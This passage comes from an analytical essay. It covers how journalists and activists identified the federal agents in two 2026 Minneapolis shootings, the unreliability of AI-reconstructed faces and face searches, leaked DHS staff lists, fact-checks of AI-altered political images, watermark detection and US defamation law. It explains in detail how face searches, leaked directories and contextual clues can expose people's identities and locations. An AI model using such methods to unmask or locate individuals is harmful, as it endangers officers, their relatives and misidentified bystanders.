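where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. The new picture can reveal no more about who he is than the still did. A generator might do well with a masked film star, if it has learned the star's face from thousands of photos and the eyes are enough to give him away. It has no such memory of a little-photographed deportation officer.

Suppose the visible part of the face would fit one man in 10,000. Among roughly 130 million American men, that leaves 13,000 who might be behind the mask. The generator gives the man in the picture a single jaw and mouth, but this doesn't narrow the group. Users could have seen that the generated face was only one possibility by comparing the results. Tuquero found that the man was smiling in some versions and held his phone with both hands instead of one in others.

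A face search makes the problem worse because it treats the drawn features the same as the photographed ones. Strangers who happen to have the invented jaw get higher similarity scores, and the right man may rank lower because his jaw is different.

### ICE List's earlier searches

Activists had been doing this for months before Good's death. Dominick Skinner, an Irishman living in the Netherlands, founded ICE List in June 2025 to publish the names of immigration enforcement staff. *AI is unmasking ICE officers. Can Washington do anything about it?*, a 2025 Politico report by Ng, describes the method. Skinner's tool uses screenshots from videos of arrests to generate its best guess at each officer's bare face. Volunteers run the generated faces through PimEyes, which may lead them to a social media profile. Other volunteers check the candidates before the site posts a name. Skinner estimated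 that the group had identified at least 20 masked officials this way, and said the tool worked if at least 35% of the face was visible.

Techdirt's *Activists Are Using AI To ‘Identify’ ICE Officers* calls it a "non-starter" to claim that 35% of a face can accurately determine the rest. The technology blog, which is critical of ICE, adds that it would not trust the police with such a tool either. Ng cites a 2019 study from Georgetown University's law school, which found that some US police departments had done something similar, searching for suspects with digitally altered photos and artists' sketches.

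Skinner said that about 60% of the results were wrong matches. The other 40% don't show that the tool draws hidden features correctly, because a search engine can match the eyes and forehead, which are real. A completed face may still help, since software trained on whole faces can probably detect and align it more easily. A fair test would search for the same officers using images with and without the drawn part.

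With that many wrong matches, the accuracy of the published names depends almost entirely on the volunteers' checks. Out of 100 matches, 40 would be right and 60 wrong. If the checkers approved all the right ones and caught 90% of the wrong ones, the site would publish 46 names, and six of them, or 13%, would belong to innocent people. To keep that share below 1%, the checkers would have to catch more than 99% of the wrong matches. The true proportion of wrong matches may be higher, because Skinner can count only the mistakes somebody noticed.

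### How the Star Tribune found the name

While X users were looking at the invented face, Star Tribune reporters were working on a tip. *A Fatal Encounter*, the newspaper's prize-winning entry in the Online Journalism Awards, describes how they confirmed it. On the day of the shooting, a source told reporter Liz Sawyer that the officer was Jonathan Ross. At about the same time, Kristi Noem, then homeland security secretary, defended the officer and mentioned that a driver had once dragged him with a car. Sawyer, her colleague Andy Mannix and the paper's federal courts reporter looked for a criminal case over such an incident and found one.

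A driver in Bloomington, a suburb of Minneapolis, dragged an ICE officer in June 2025, and a jury convicted him of assault that December. The 13-page indictment did not name the officer, but Sawyer, Mannix and Nelson report in *Star Tribune identifies ICE agent who fatally shot woman in Minneapolis* that other papers in the case did, including hospital photographs, the witness list and the jury instructions. On 8 January, DHS confirmed that the man who shot Good was the officer dragged in Bloomington. The Star Tribune published Ross's name that day.

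This is contextual identification, and it is much stronger than any match to a masked face. The government said the shooter was the officer in the Bloomington case, and according to the court papers that officer was Ross. The identification fails only if one of those statements is false, and DHS had no obvious reason to point reporters towards the wrong man. The story also cites a law enforcement source who confirmed the name, but that may be the same person who supplied the tip, so a careful reader would count them as one source.

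Ross's name and photo were already circulating online when the paper published, and so was the gun-shop owner's name. Readers of X on the morning of 8 January could not have told which name was right from the number of posts.

DHS refused to confirm the name. Its spokeswoman, Tricia McLaughlin, called the newspaper reckless and demanded that it delete the story. Her complaint is awkward because her department and Vice President JD Vance had given out the details that made the search easy. Officials can hardly use an officer's history to justify a killing and then object when reporters use it to identify him. Vance had cited the dragging to defend the officer, asking whether he might be "a little bit sensitive about somebody ramming him".

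The Intercept's *ICE Agent Who Shot Renee Nicole Good Identified as Jonathan Ross* (2026) followed with a photo captioned "Jon Ross in Iraq" from the Facebook page of a man whom public records list as Ross's father. The Intercept judged that the man in the photo closely resembled the officer at the scene. A likeness between an old photo and a masked man is weak evidence, and the court records had already made it unnecessary.

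### ProPublica and the two officers in the Pretti case

No comparable clue existed for the men who shot Pretti. The masks and the confusion of the struggle made it hard even to tell the agents apart on video. CBP refused to release the names. It told some members of Congress in a notice that two agents had fired their Glock pistols, but did not name them. A Minneapolis spokesperson said the city had no information on the shooters, and the governor's office said it had not received the names either.

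A week after the shooting, ProPublica, a non-profit investigative newsroom, named the two as the Border Patrol agent Jesus Ochoa and the CBP officer Raymundo Gutierrez. Its reporters had seen government records that listed them as the shooters. The reporters called both men several times, but neither answered. DHS referred questions to the FBI, which declined to comment.

A record from the officers' own agency is strong corroboration. But these records, unlike the papers in the Bloomington case, were not open to the public, so readers had to trust that ProPublica had seen genuine documents and read them correctly.

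The editors explained their decision in a note, which Outside the Beltway's *Fine Line Between Public Right to Know and Doxxing* reprints in full. They wrote that few investigations "deserve more sunlight" than one into two masked agents who fired ten shots at a man on the ground. They added that the government had kept the names from Congress and from state and local police, and that hiding an officer's identity after a public shooting broke sharply with normal practice. They argued that such secrecy denies the public its most basic means of holding officers to account.

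The point about state and local police is the most important of these, because publication gave Minnesota officials names that federal officials had not given them. If every investigator had already known the names, publishing them would mainly have informed readers.

### Whether officers who kill should be anonymous

ICE says its officers wear masks "for safety, not secrecy". Its spokeswoman Tanya Roman told Politico that lists of names threaten officers' lives, and that people increasingly target and assault officers and their families. McLaughlin also spoke of a surge in assaults and death threats when she asked the Star Tribune to remove its story. Neither statement shows how many attacks followed the publication of a name rather than a confrontation in the street. But the risk is credible even without that figure, given how angry people were in January 2026.

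James Joyner, a professor of security studies and former army officer, makes a more careful case against ProPublica on Outside the Beltway, a political blog. He thinks police should normally be identifiable, and he initially thought the shooting was unjustified. But he argues that the names do nothing for accountability, because cameras had recorded the killing from several angles and investigators already knew who the officers were. He writes that the real obstacle was a chain of command that saw nothing wrong. In his view, publishing the names therefore increased the danger without helping to bring about justice, unless readers were meant to deliver it themselves.

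Some replies under his article support his fears. One reader wrote that the two men should "very much be afraid" of what fellow citizens might do to them, though the same reader had also mentioned lawful pressure such as social ostracism.

The better argument for naming officers is that the state gives them weapons and the power to use them on the public, and people can't check how officers use this power without knowing who they are. In Democracy Now!'s *ProPublica Identifies CBP Agents Who Fatally Shot ICU Nurse Alex Pretti* (2026), ProPublica reporter J. David McSwane called identifying the officers "the first line of accountability" for families and for prosecutors. With a name, a reporter can look for earlier complaints or shootings, and a family can sue a particular person. Sawyer and colleagues note that Minnesota already typically makes public the names of state and local officers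 involved in shootings, except those working undercover.

Another reader told Joyner that if he shot someone on Fifth Avenue and police arrested him, his name would be public. The comparison is imperfect because nobody had arrested the officers, but that is partly why their names mattered. An arrest or a charge normally makes a name public without help from the press. In September 2026, for example, *ICE officer faces federal charges for lying over shooting of Venezuelan immigrant* (Lucas and Bustillo, 2026) reported on Christian Castro, whom federal prosecutors had charged over his account of another January shooting in Minneapolis, and called the case a rare attempt by the Justice Department to hold immigration officers accountable. When prosecutors bring no case, the public depends on reporters to learn an officer's name.

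Joyner was wrong that all the relevant investigators knew the names, because Minnesota's investigators did not, but he was closer to the truth about what the names could achieve. In October 2026 Biesecker and VanCleave reported that federal prosecutors had stopped sharing evidence on both killings with the state. Minnesota had sued for access in March and was still seeking the officers' phones and recordings of key interviews. Pretti's parents said the government was shielding the officers.

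The civil courts offer another route. Good's family filed two lawsuits on 1 October, according to FOX 9's *Renee Good shooting* (2026). Law360's *Family Of Renée Good Sues Feds Over Fatal ICE Shooting* reports that the defendants include the United States, the officer who shot her and other federal officials.

### The name, the home, the family and the past

The reasons for naming an officer who has killed someone justify publishing his name, his agency and his part in the shooting, but not where he lives. Nobody needs his address to judge what he did, and the people most likely to use it are those who want to frighten him. The Intercept sent someone to an address listed for Ross and reported that nobody answered. The visit was reasonable because he deserved a chance to respond. The article didn't print the address, but it did say that the house was outside Minneapolis and that property records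 showed a loan through a programme for veterans. Those details gave hostile readers two more clues to its location and added almost nothing about the shooting.

Naming an officer can never be fully separated from exposing their personal details. Ng notes that anyone can easily buy most Americans' personal information with only a name, and Skinner conceded that a name alone would be enough to find an officer's details. This is a reason to require strong evidence and serious conduct before publishing a name, and also a reason to improve data protection. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told Politico that people should be able to have such information removed from the internet, and that the ability to identify police on duty was not the problem.

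However, some details protect people who share an officer's name. Publishing a name alone exposes all of them, as happened to the publisher of the Star Tribune. ProPublica gave the two officers' ages, employers and years of joining, and The Intercept gave Ross's age and field office. These facts don't reveal anyone's home address, and a namesake can use them to show that he is someone else.

Relatives have a stronger claim to be left alone, because they took no part in the shooting. The Intercept called a number linked to Ross's father, who hung up when the reporter asked about his son. Like the visit to the house, the call was a legitimate attempt to check the story. Telling readers that the father had a Facebook page with photos of his son was a worse decision, because it gave angry strangers an easy way to reach him.

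ProPublica interviewed and named the former wife of one of the officers, which is what first alarmed Joyner. The former wife described his degree, his long-held ambition to join the Border Patrol and the guns he owned when they separated in 2021. McSwane later said on Democracy Now! that the divorce had been acrimonious, which readers of the original article did not learn. A former spouse may know a man's character well, but she may also have reasons to describe it unkindly. Naming her also made her easy to find for people who wanted to punish her for talking or to reach him through her.

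An officer's past is worth publishing when it bears on the shooting. Ross's injuries in Bloomington do, because the government used them to explain his state of mind. So do an officer's training and any earlier complaints about his use of force. Both men in the Pretti case had served for years, which is relevant because it contradicts the idea that a raw recruit panicked. A private gun collection is much less relevant, because owning guns is legal and has little bearing on whether these shots were justified. McSwane told Democracy Now! that it was hard to find details on agents, who are instructed to remove themselves from the internet. That may explain why the former wife's memories took up so much space.

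### Leaked lists and blocked links

ICE List more than tripled in size after the shooting of Good. The site had about 2,000 names until mid-January, when Skinner received a leak of about 4,500 more, which he said came from a DHS employee. He told Migrant Insider, a newsletter critical of the deportations, that the shooting had been "the last straw for many people". Police1's *‘ICE List’ doxxing site alleges DHS whistleblower leaked identities of 4,500 agents* reports that only about 2,000 of the people named in the leak were frontline officers, while the other 2,500 or so worked in support roles.

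Using a leaked staff list lets the site avoid the errors of AI unmasking, but it means naming most people because of who employs them. The Star Tribune and ProPublica named three men because of what they had done. The case for naming officers who kill does not support naming a payroll clerk who appears on the list.

Later in January, Meta began blocking links to ICE List on Facebook, Instagram and Threads after allowing them for more than six months, according to TheWrap's *Meta Blocks Instagram and Facebook Users From Posting ‘ICE List’*. Engadget's *Meta blocks links to ICE List, a Wiki that names agents* explains that the site is also a wiki documenting incidents involving immigration agents. The block therefore also stopped users from sharing its pages on incidents such as violent arrests.

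On 28 October 2026, Distributed Denial of Secrets, a US non-profit that publishes hacked and leaked data, released a much larger leak, named Icepick, with records on 41,191 DHS employees and contractors. *ICE Agents Hid Behind Masks Under Trump. Europeans Published Their Names Online* (Manríquez, 2026) says the records include job titles, work emails, phone numbers and office locations. The hackers argued that DHS staff "have our information, so it's only fair that we have theirs". *Hackers expose the identities of more than 40,000 DHS employees* (Romo, 2026) reports a similar defence, that the government's lack of transparency made the unmasking fair.

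That reasoning treats everyone in the department alike. About 15% of the records belong to Citizenship and Immigration Services, which mainly processes applications. Others carry group labels such as "Undercover Operations", so the leak did not leave out undercover officers, the only ones Minnesota leaves unnamed when it names its own. Some records are also out of date. Reuters matched six people to outside records and confirmed details with three more by telephone, which suggests that the data is genuine but is little evidence that any particular entry is still correct.

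A reporter might use such a directory to check a face match, and it would help less than it seems to. In the earlier sum for Larry Brock's squadron patch, replace the squadron's 1,000 men with the directory's 41,191 people, treated for simplicity as all men. The expected number of strangers who pass the face search and also work for DHS is then

900 × 41,191 / 130,000,000 ≈ 0.29.

That is about a one in four chance that at least one stranger appears in the directory, around 40 times the figure for the patch. The reporter would also be matching by name, and a person with a common name may be mistaken for somebody else. ICE List said it would add enforcement staff from Icepick only after confirming them.

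The government tried to have the archive taken down. Starks (2026), in *Leaked DHS employee archive, Icepick, faces challenges to stay online*, reports that a DHS contractor requested its removal and that the site went offline for a time before returning elsewhere. Its Icelandic host had refused to delete the data, and by then the publishers had also released a copy that anyone could run on a laptop. Constantin (2026), in *DHS leak*, reports that the social network Bluesky blocked links to the archive, which can slow the spread of the tens of thousands of names in it but can't make them secret again.

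### Bills to punish naming and bills to require it

Skinner's project was legal under US law when Politico examined it in 2025. That June, Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, had introduced the Protecting Law Enforcement from Doxxing Act. By Ng's account, the bill would make it a crime to publish a federal officer's name with the intent to obstruct a criminal investigation. A newspaper that names an officer after a shooting is usually trying to help an investigation, so a court that read the bill strictly should not apply it to the paper. An editor might still hesitate to publish a name if a prosecutor could allege that intent and leave the paper to disprove it at its own expense.

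States are considering their own laws. Roebuck (2026), in *Ohio bill would make doxxing officers a felony*, reports that the Ohio proposal followed a nationwide online backlash against a local police officer whom the authorities had cleared of wrongdoing. His case shows why such bills attract support, since an officer can face abuse from strangers even when he has broken no rule. The threat to journalism depends on how a law defines doxxing. A ban on publishing home addresses or information about relatives to intimidate officers would restrict reporters very little. But if publishing a name alone counts as doxxing, reporting who fired a gun in a public street could become a crime.

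Some Democrats support the VISIBLE Act, which would require immigration officers to identify themselves clearly. Senator Gary Peters of Michigan co-sponsored the bill, and an aide told Politico that he also had serious concerns about outside groups using facial recognition to identify agents. These positions are consistent, because people have less reason to guess at a face when the officer wears identification. Even a badge number would let a witness or a family report a particular officer without publishing his name. But the public would still depend on the agency to reveal whose number it was, and DHS refused to give a name in both Minneapolis shootings.

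## Fact-checking misattributed and altered political pictures

Fact-checkers ask separately whether a picture shows the person named in the caption and whether anyone has altered it, because a picture can have either problem without the other. The face that Grok generated for the officer who shot Renee Good had both. Software had invented half of it, and users then gave it somebody else's name.

Showing that a caption names the wrong person is often easier than identifying the right one, because it takes only one solid contradiction, while identification requires ruling out everyone else the person might be. In May 2022, posts claimed that a photo showed a particular man among the Ukrainian soldiers surrendering in Mariupol. The news agency AFP found that the Russian state outlet Sputnik had published the photo on 14 April, more than a month before the surrender. Sputnik had described it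 as showing prisoners of war at a memorial event in Luhansk, some 200 miles away. The date proved that the photo did not show the surrender. AFP also asked the man himself, and his answer mattered because he could still have been a prisoner in April. AFP did not need to identify the prisoner who was really in the photo for either step.

Sometimes the person named in a caption doesn't exist. In *Photo of ‘US army general killed in Gaza’ is actually old image*, the British fact-checker Full Fact reports that a defence official confirmed the US had no general of that name. Full Fact also found that the picture was an old one from Iraq.

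### Five checks, in order

It makes sense to start with the checks that intrude least on the people in the picture.

1. **Reverse image search.** The fact-checker submits the picture, and a search engine returns pages that carry the same picture or a near copy. Unlike a face search, it matches the whole image, including clothes and background. It therefore finds other copies of one photo, not other photos of one person, and lookalikes are much less of a problem. Heavy cropping or mirroring can defeat it, so an empty result proves little.
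2. **Finding the original.** The oldest copy in the results may itself be a copy. The best version has an early date, a full frame and a caption by someone who was in a position to know who was there.
3. **Comparing versions.** After lining up two versions, *A* and *B*, software can calculate the difference in brightness at each point, |*A* − *B*|. Two photos taken moments apart differ in many places, because people and cameras move. If somebody has retouched one part of a photo, the large differences are concentrated there, with faint noise from compression elsewhere.
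4. **Reading provenance data.** This is information about where a file came from, such as the camera's date and settings, a signed record of edits, or an invisible watermark from an AI image generator.
5. **Contacting the subject.** That can mean the person named in the caption, the person actually shown, or both.

Comparing copies of a photo can mislead people who expect them to be identical. When users doubted a photo of Senator Mitch McConnell, some pointed to a differently framed copy as the "original". An expert told PolitiFact that the difference appeared to be a simple crop, and that a little blurring was also normal.

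### A student photo and a supposed general

On the day Renee Nicole Good died, users of several social networks shared a photo of a woman they said was her. One post asking people to share it in Good's honour had more than 600,000 views. *This isn't a photo of Renee Nicole Good* (Briceño, 2026), a PolitiFact check, used a reverse image search to trace the photo to a 2020 Facebook post by a department at Good's university. The Facebook post had pictures of several students, including Good under an earlier surname, and its caption identified the woman in the viral photo as someone else.

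Someone probably searched for Good's old name, found the right post and copied the wrong picture from it. The caption is good evidence because the department knew its students and wrote it more than five years before anyone had a reason to confuse the two women. Briceño also checked other photos of Good in news reports, and none showed the woman in the viral photo.

PolitiFact did not print the other woman's name, but it gave the university, the department, the year and the occasion of the post, so a reader could find her name within minutes. Readers need some way to check a fact-checker's work, but "a 2020 post by her university" would have been almost as convincing and would have made her harder to identify.

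The posts were meant kindly, but the woman was still at risk. AFP's *'Misrepresent reality': AI-altered shooting image surfaces in US Senate* (2026) reports that some X users used Grok to digitally undress Good in an old photo. Anyone who did the same to the misattributed photo would have abused a woman with no connection to the shooting.

Several US and British outlets presented a man photographed in military uniform as a retired Russian major general whom the army had called back to fight in Ukraine. According to GIJN's *Facial Recognition Made Easy*, Belgian fact-checkers at Knack searched PimEyes and found no match for his face. The search did match two other people in the photo, and further research showed that the man was a former border guard.

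A real general might also be missing from the index, so the failed search was not evidence that he wasn't one. The matches on his companions were more useful. GIJN does not describe how they led to the border guard, but a companion's page may show the same occasion with a caption, or lead to someone who remembers where each person stood.

When a search finds matches for two people in one picture, a connection between them can also help confirm both matches. Suppose one in 5,000 people in the index belongs to a given veterans' group. If both matches are wrong and the first stranger belongs to the group, the chance that the second does too is only about 1 in 5,000, so coincidence is a poor explanation when both belong. This reasoning fails if the search engine has indexed few sites from the region, as may have happened with Gaza.

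When a caption names someone, a fact-checker can use face recognition more simply, by comparing the picture with known photos of that person. A low similarity score on clear photos is a reason to doubt the caption. A high score is stronger evidence here than after a face search, unless the caption writer chose the name because that person resembles the one pictured.

A face search can also show how somebody made a fake. In November 2025, DW examined a video of a supposed Ukrainian conscript, circulating with the claim that men as young as 23 were being sent to the front. The minimum age was 25 and the soldier's helmet looked wrong, so DW could call the video false without knowing whose face it was. A face search then showed that the AI-generated soldier had the face of a real Russian streamer. If the streamer had not agreed to this, whoever made the video wronged him as well as misleading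 viewers.

### The arrested lawyer's tears

On 22 January 2026, federal agents arrested Nekima Levy Armstrong over a protest that had disrupted a church service in St Paul, Minnesota. At 10:21 a.m. Eastern time, Kristi Noem, then homeland security secretary, posted a photo of Levy Armstrong with a neutral expression. At 10:54 the White House posted an altered version that showed her weeping, with no label disclosing the change. Vice President JD Vance reposted the altered version.

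Associated Press reporters noticed that an officer's badge and the lights behind a curtain were in the same positions in both pictures of the arrested church protester, so the pictures were not two photos from different moments (San Mateo Daily Journal, *FACT FOCUS*). Hany Farid, an image analyst at Berkeley, overlaid the two and also concluded that the White House version was manipulated (Daily Herald, *White House shares doctored image portraying arrested church protester in tears*).

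An overlay shows that two pictures differ, but not which one is the altered version. Other evidence ruled out the possibility that Noem's staff had removed real tears and posted the result first. Levy Armstrong's lawyer, who was there, said that she had been calm. He had an interest in saying so, but her husband had also filmed the arrest. Brook and Raza (2026), in *Minnesota activist released after she catches White House manipulating images*, report that she does not appear to cry at any point in the video, which lasts more than seven minutes and follows her into a government vehicle.

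The White House did not defend the picture as genuine. Its spokesman Kaelan Dorr replied, "The memes will continue." The picture may have been intended as a joke, but a realistic picture without a label doesn't look like one to someone scrolling past it.

Fact-checkers did not need to identify the woman. The attorney general had already announced her arrest by name, and she was a civil rights lawyer and former president of the Minneapolis NAACP. The officer escorting her appears blurred in the White House version, so she is the only recognisable person in it.

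The altered picture had about 2.5 million views on X by that afternoon, and corrections then spread it further. CBS News' *White House posts an altered photo of Minnesota protester's arrest* and The Minnesota Star Tribune's *White House posted altered photo depicting activist Nekima Levy Armstrong crying* (2026) both printed the two versions side by side, and the Star Tribune marked the altered one with a red box and line. None of these reports measures how many people first saw the altered picture in a correction, and the view count on X doesn't separate people who believed the picture from those who came to complain about it.

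Reprinting was justified here because so many people had already seen the false version and the government had published it. But a picture made to humiliate someone can still do so with a red box around it, and her lawyer told CBS that the picture would prejudice potential jurors. The prosecution was still under way in November, according to Burris in *Prosecution of church protesters hits snag over anti-Christian allegations*, so later stories about the case would do better to use the original photo and describe the change in words.

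### The letters on Kilmar Abrego Garcia's hand

In March 2025 the US government deported Kilmar Abrego Garcia to El Salvador despite an order not to send him there. On 18 April, President Trump posted a picture of himself holding a photo of a tattooed hand, and wrote that Abrego Garcia had "MS-13", the name of a gang, tattooed on his knuckles. Abrego Garcia's family and lawyers have consistently denied that he belongs to the gang.

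The photo of Abrego Garcia's hand in Trump's post shows a marijuana leaf, a smiley face, a cross and a skull, one on each finger, with the characters M, S, 1 and 3 above them. *Donald Trump's altered Abrego Garcia photo* (Jacobson, 2025) compares it with other pictures of the hand, including one that Salvadoran officials took the day before the post. Those pictures show the four symbols but not the characters. PolitiFact asked the White House and Abrego Garcia's lawyers about the photo, and neither replied.

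Whoever added the characters may not have meant to pass them off as tattoos. TheWrap's *Trump Posts Photoshopped Image of Kilmar Abrego Garcia’s Knuckle Tattoos* points out that they are in a computer font and line up neatly, with typed words beneath the symbols. They look like labels for a theory that the leaf stands for M, the smile for S, and so on. The false claim came from Trump, who told ABC News on 29 April that the letters themselves were tattooed and "Not 'interpreted'", as Jacobson (2025) reports in *President Donald Trump says Kilmar Abrego Garcia has ‘MS-13’ on his knuckles*.

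The letters therefore have to be checked separately from the leaf and the skull. Other photographs can show that the letters are not tattoos, but not what the two symbols mean. PolitiFact asked gang researchers, who did not recognise the symbols as signs of MS-13. Several added that tattoos alone would not prove membership.

Identity mattered more in this check than in Levy Armstrong's case, because comparing two hands is useless unless both belong to the same man. Both photos showed the same four symbols on the fingers of a left hand, which is a far better match than most faces provide, so no face was needed. The Salvadoran photo also came from a meeting between Abrego Garcia and a US senator.

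Arguing about the photo prolonged the attention it received. Trump shared it repeatedly, and the claim reached a television audience in the ABC interview 11 days after his first post. The interviewer could hardly have left it unchallenged, but viewers who hadn't followed the story heard a president link a man's name to a gang and a journalist disagree, which is less clear than seeing the two photographs together.

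### A sharper picture of the Pretti shooting

In January 2026, a senator displayed an AI-sharpened version of a dark, blurry still from a bystander's video of Alex Pretti's death. Thompson (2026), in *Fact Check*, found the moment 1 minute and 3 seconds into a copy of the video and laid the sharpened version over it. In that version, a kneeling agent had no head or hands, another agent's hand with a clear wedding ring appeared where his head should have been, and a boot had become a chunk of ice.

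Roley's AFP article *AI-enhanced image depicting shooting of Minnesota nurse includes hallucinations* found the same footage through a reverse image search. This kind of tool redraws the whole image, so subtracting one picture from the other would have shown differences almost everywhere and been little help. Fact-checkers had to compare the pictures shape by shape. Full Fact's *AI-enhanced image of Minneapolis shooting shared online* (2026) found that most of the general shapes matched, which showed that the picture came from a real scene, although many details were invented.

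The worst of those details concerned the object in Pretti's right hand. Some users said it was a weapon, but the footage shows a phone. PolitiFact found another AI version in which he holds something resembling a handgun. The main dispute about his death was whether he had threatened the agents, and the software had in effect produced false evidence about it. The ring could also have done harm, because the officers' names were still secret and an amateur investigator might have used it to rule out an unmarried agent or accuse a married one.

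Senator Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, showed the picture on the Senate floor on 29 January, in a speech condemning the killing. The next day his office told AFP that staff had not realised the image had been "slightly edited". That description understated the alteration, since the picture included a headless man. Durbin could have made his argument with the real footage, and the altered image gave his opponents an easy way to attack him instead of answering his argument.

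Nobody had to identify Pretti, whose name was already public, or any of the agents. The correction spread the picture, because reports on the senator's mistake had to explain what he had shown. Showing at least part of it is useful here because readers can see the missing head for themselves and don't have to rely on an expert. A newsroom could crop the picture to the flaws so that it shows less of a man's last moments.

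The cable channel MS NOW aired a photo of Alex Pretti from the internet without realising it had been edited with AI, according to PetaPixel's *This AI-Enhanced Photo of Alex Pretti Was Aired by Major News Outlets* (2026). The edit broadened his shoulders, among other changes. These changes could mislead a fact-checker who used the portrait to decide whether he appeared in another picture. Reference photos should come from the family, an employer or another source close to the original.

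### What provenance data can prove

The Intercept tried to find out how somebody had altered the picture of Levy Armstrong. Google adds an invisible watermark, SynthID, to images that its AI tools make or edit, and people can check for it by uploading a picture to Google's chatbot, Gemini. The Intercept's *Google’s AI Detection Tool Can’t Decide* (2026) describes three checks of the same picture. The first result was that Google's AI had altered it, the second was that it was an authentic photograph, with no mention of SynthID, and the third was that Google's AI had not made it.

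By then, The Intercept's *White House Doctored Photo With AI* (2026) had reported the first result. The outlet later changed the article and its headline. The original photo and the lawyer's account still supported the article's main claim, except for the part about whose software was responsible. Farid thought AI was likely involved, but the comparison proved only that the photo had been altered.

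Lead Stories (2026) found in July that when a user uploaded several files in one chat, Gemini appeared to repeat the first file's SynthID result for the others. Starting a new chat for every file should prevent this. The fault doesn't obviously explain The Intercept's trouble, because Gemini returned different results for different files in the first test.

Even a reliable watermark detection shows only that a participating tool made or edited at least part of the image. Google's SynthID watermark helped expose a fabricated photo of McConnell after users had shared screenshots of it, according to The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*. OpenAI joined the SynthID scheme in May 2026 and also attaches C2PA metadata, which records a file's origin. But many tools use neither, so finding no mark doesn't prove that a picture is genuine. EBU Spotlight,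 from the European Broadcasting Union, reports that SynthID failed on a photo of a screen displaying a Google AI image. Screenshots don't preserve camera metadata, and Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* advises using the original file.

A picture that a detector flags as AI can still show a real scene. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) examined a picture of Igor Chaika, the head of a Russian state agency, that an OpenAI tool flagged as AI. Somebody had edited a genuine picture of him. The closest match was a real video from Sputnik, in which his features looked slightly different.

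General AI detectors, which look for statistical traces instead of a watermark, are less reliable. NewsGuard, which rates news sources, tested five detectors on 45 images, and at least one result differed from the others for 35 of them. Some detectors flagged real photos with light touch-ups as fully AI-generated, so a newsroom that relied on one could dismiss an authentic picture.

### Correcting a false name without repeating it

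The woman in the student photo and the former border guard had done nothing to put themselves in the news. The newsworthy fact is that many people believed something false about them, and a correction can report that without identifying them.

A correction can also introduce a false claim to people who had never heard it. If a correction reaches 50,000 readers, for example, and a tenth of them have seen the false post, it can help 5,000 people, but it shows the other 45,000 a stranger's face beside a famous name. If one in 100 of those later remembers the face and the name but forgets that the link was false, the correction has created 450 new mistakes. It is still worthwhile if it sets most of the 5,000 right, but blurring the face gives nearly the same benefit with less harm, because people who saw the post will recognise the picture from its background and clothes.

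Blurring the woman's face also stops the correction from misleading future researchers. A face search engine may index the fact-check, and somebody who later searches for her face would then find it on a page full of references to Renee Good. A solid block is safer than a light blur, which leaves some information behind. Any label should run across the picture so that users can't crop it off. Other people in the picture need covering too, as with Klette's capoeira class.

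The best illustration for a fact-check of the student photo is a genuine picture of Good. PolitiFact used a screenshot of her picture from the same university post. A fact-check can describe the border guard simply as "a former border guard", because his old job disproves the claim and his name adds nothing. GIJN's guide still reprints the photo as a teaching example, with a yellow box around him, which keeps his picture in circulation.

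Printing a person's name makes sense when the false post has already spread it and the person wants a public denial, or when the person's public role makes the name part of the story. A reporter may have to identify a private person to ask whether they want a public denial, but she can do that without publishing anything. She should explain that the article will stay online and appear in searches for the name. If the person can't be reached, leaving the name out is safer.

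Headlines deserve the same care because many people read nothing else. The headline "This isn't a photo of Renee Nicole Good" puts the correction first. PolitiFact's headline on the ABC interview opens with Trump's claim about Abrego Garcia's knuckles and puts the verdict, "Pants on Fire!", at the end, where a phone screen or a search result may cut it off.

If hardly anyone has seen a false identification, it may be best to privately ask the person who posted it to take it down. An outlet that published the wrong picture itself should correct it publicly. It should replace the photo, say at the top of the story what was wrong, and tell any other outlets that took the picture from it.

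## How law and press codes treat private people in the news

A person wrongly named by a newspaper may sue even after the paper prints a correction. In the United States, what they must prove depends mainly on whether the law treats them as a public or private person. European courts consider that as one factor among several, and they are more willing than American courts to hear complaints about the publication of an accurate name or picture.

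### Who counts as a public figure in the US

Defamation is a false statement of fact that damages someone's reputation. American courts still use the categories that the U.S. Supreme Court set out in *Gertz v. Robert Welch, Inc.* (1974). Elmer Gertz was a Chicago lawyer representing the family of a youth whom a policeman had killed. The magazine of the John Birch Society, a far-right group, called Gertz a "Leninist", wrongly implied that he had a criminal record, and printed his photo with a caption accusing him of harassing the policeman. The managing editor had checked none of this.

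The lower courts ruled for the magazine because the article dealt with a matter of public interest. The Supreme Court reversed them. Because Gertz was a private person, he did not have to prove "actual malice", which means that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

| Person suing | What puts them in the category | Fault they must prove |
|---|---|---|
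| Public official | Government office | Actual malice, for statements about their conduct or fitness for office |
| General-purpose public figure | Fame or influence so wide that it covers every subject | Actual malice |
| Limited-purpose public figure | Joining a particular public controversy, usually to influence it | Actual malice, for statements about that controversy |
| Involuntary public figure | Becoming central to a controversy without choosing to, which the Court thought "exceedingly rare" | Actual malice, for statements about that controversy |
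| Private person | None of the above | At least negligence in most states; actual malice for punitive damages |

Suppose a newspaper prints the wrong name because its reporter took a similarity score of 97% to mean a 97% chance of being right. The reporter was careless, but if they sincerely believed this, they did not suspect the name was false. A public figure who sued would probably lose, because failing to investigate does not by itself prove recklessness. A private person could win by persuading a jury that a reasonable reporter would have looked for corroboration.

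Courts consider the status of the person suing, not of the person in the photo. Most US courts treat police officers as public officials, but the Missouri gun-shop owner whom X users mistook for an immigration officer would probably sue as a private person.

The Court gave private people more protection because they have fewer opportunities to answer a false story and, more importantly in its view, because they have not chosen a public role. Social media has weakened the first reason for some people, but not for the retired Chicago firefighter, who had no accounts, or for the gun-shop owner, whose personal account Meta removed while strangers were attacking him.

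A private person who becomes newsworthy usually remains a private person in U.S. defamation cases, even if a video of them has been widely seen. In *Time v. Firestone* (1976), the Supreme Court refused to treat a widely reported divorce as a public controversy merely because it interested the public. In *Wolston v. Reader's Digest* (1979), it held that even a criminal conviction does not automatically make someone a public figure. In *Hutchinson v. Proxmire*, decided the same day, it held that publishers cannot defend themselves by pointing to fame they created.

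### When the facts are true

Because truth defeats a defamation claim, someone whom a newspaper has identified correctly may instead sue for the disclosure of private facts. In most states, they must show that the publisher made a private fact widely known, that a reasonable person would find this highly offensive, and that the fact was not of legitimate public concern. Courts usually call legitimate public concern "newsworthiness" and interpret it broadly.

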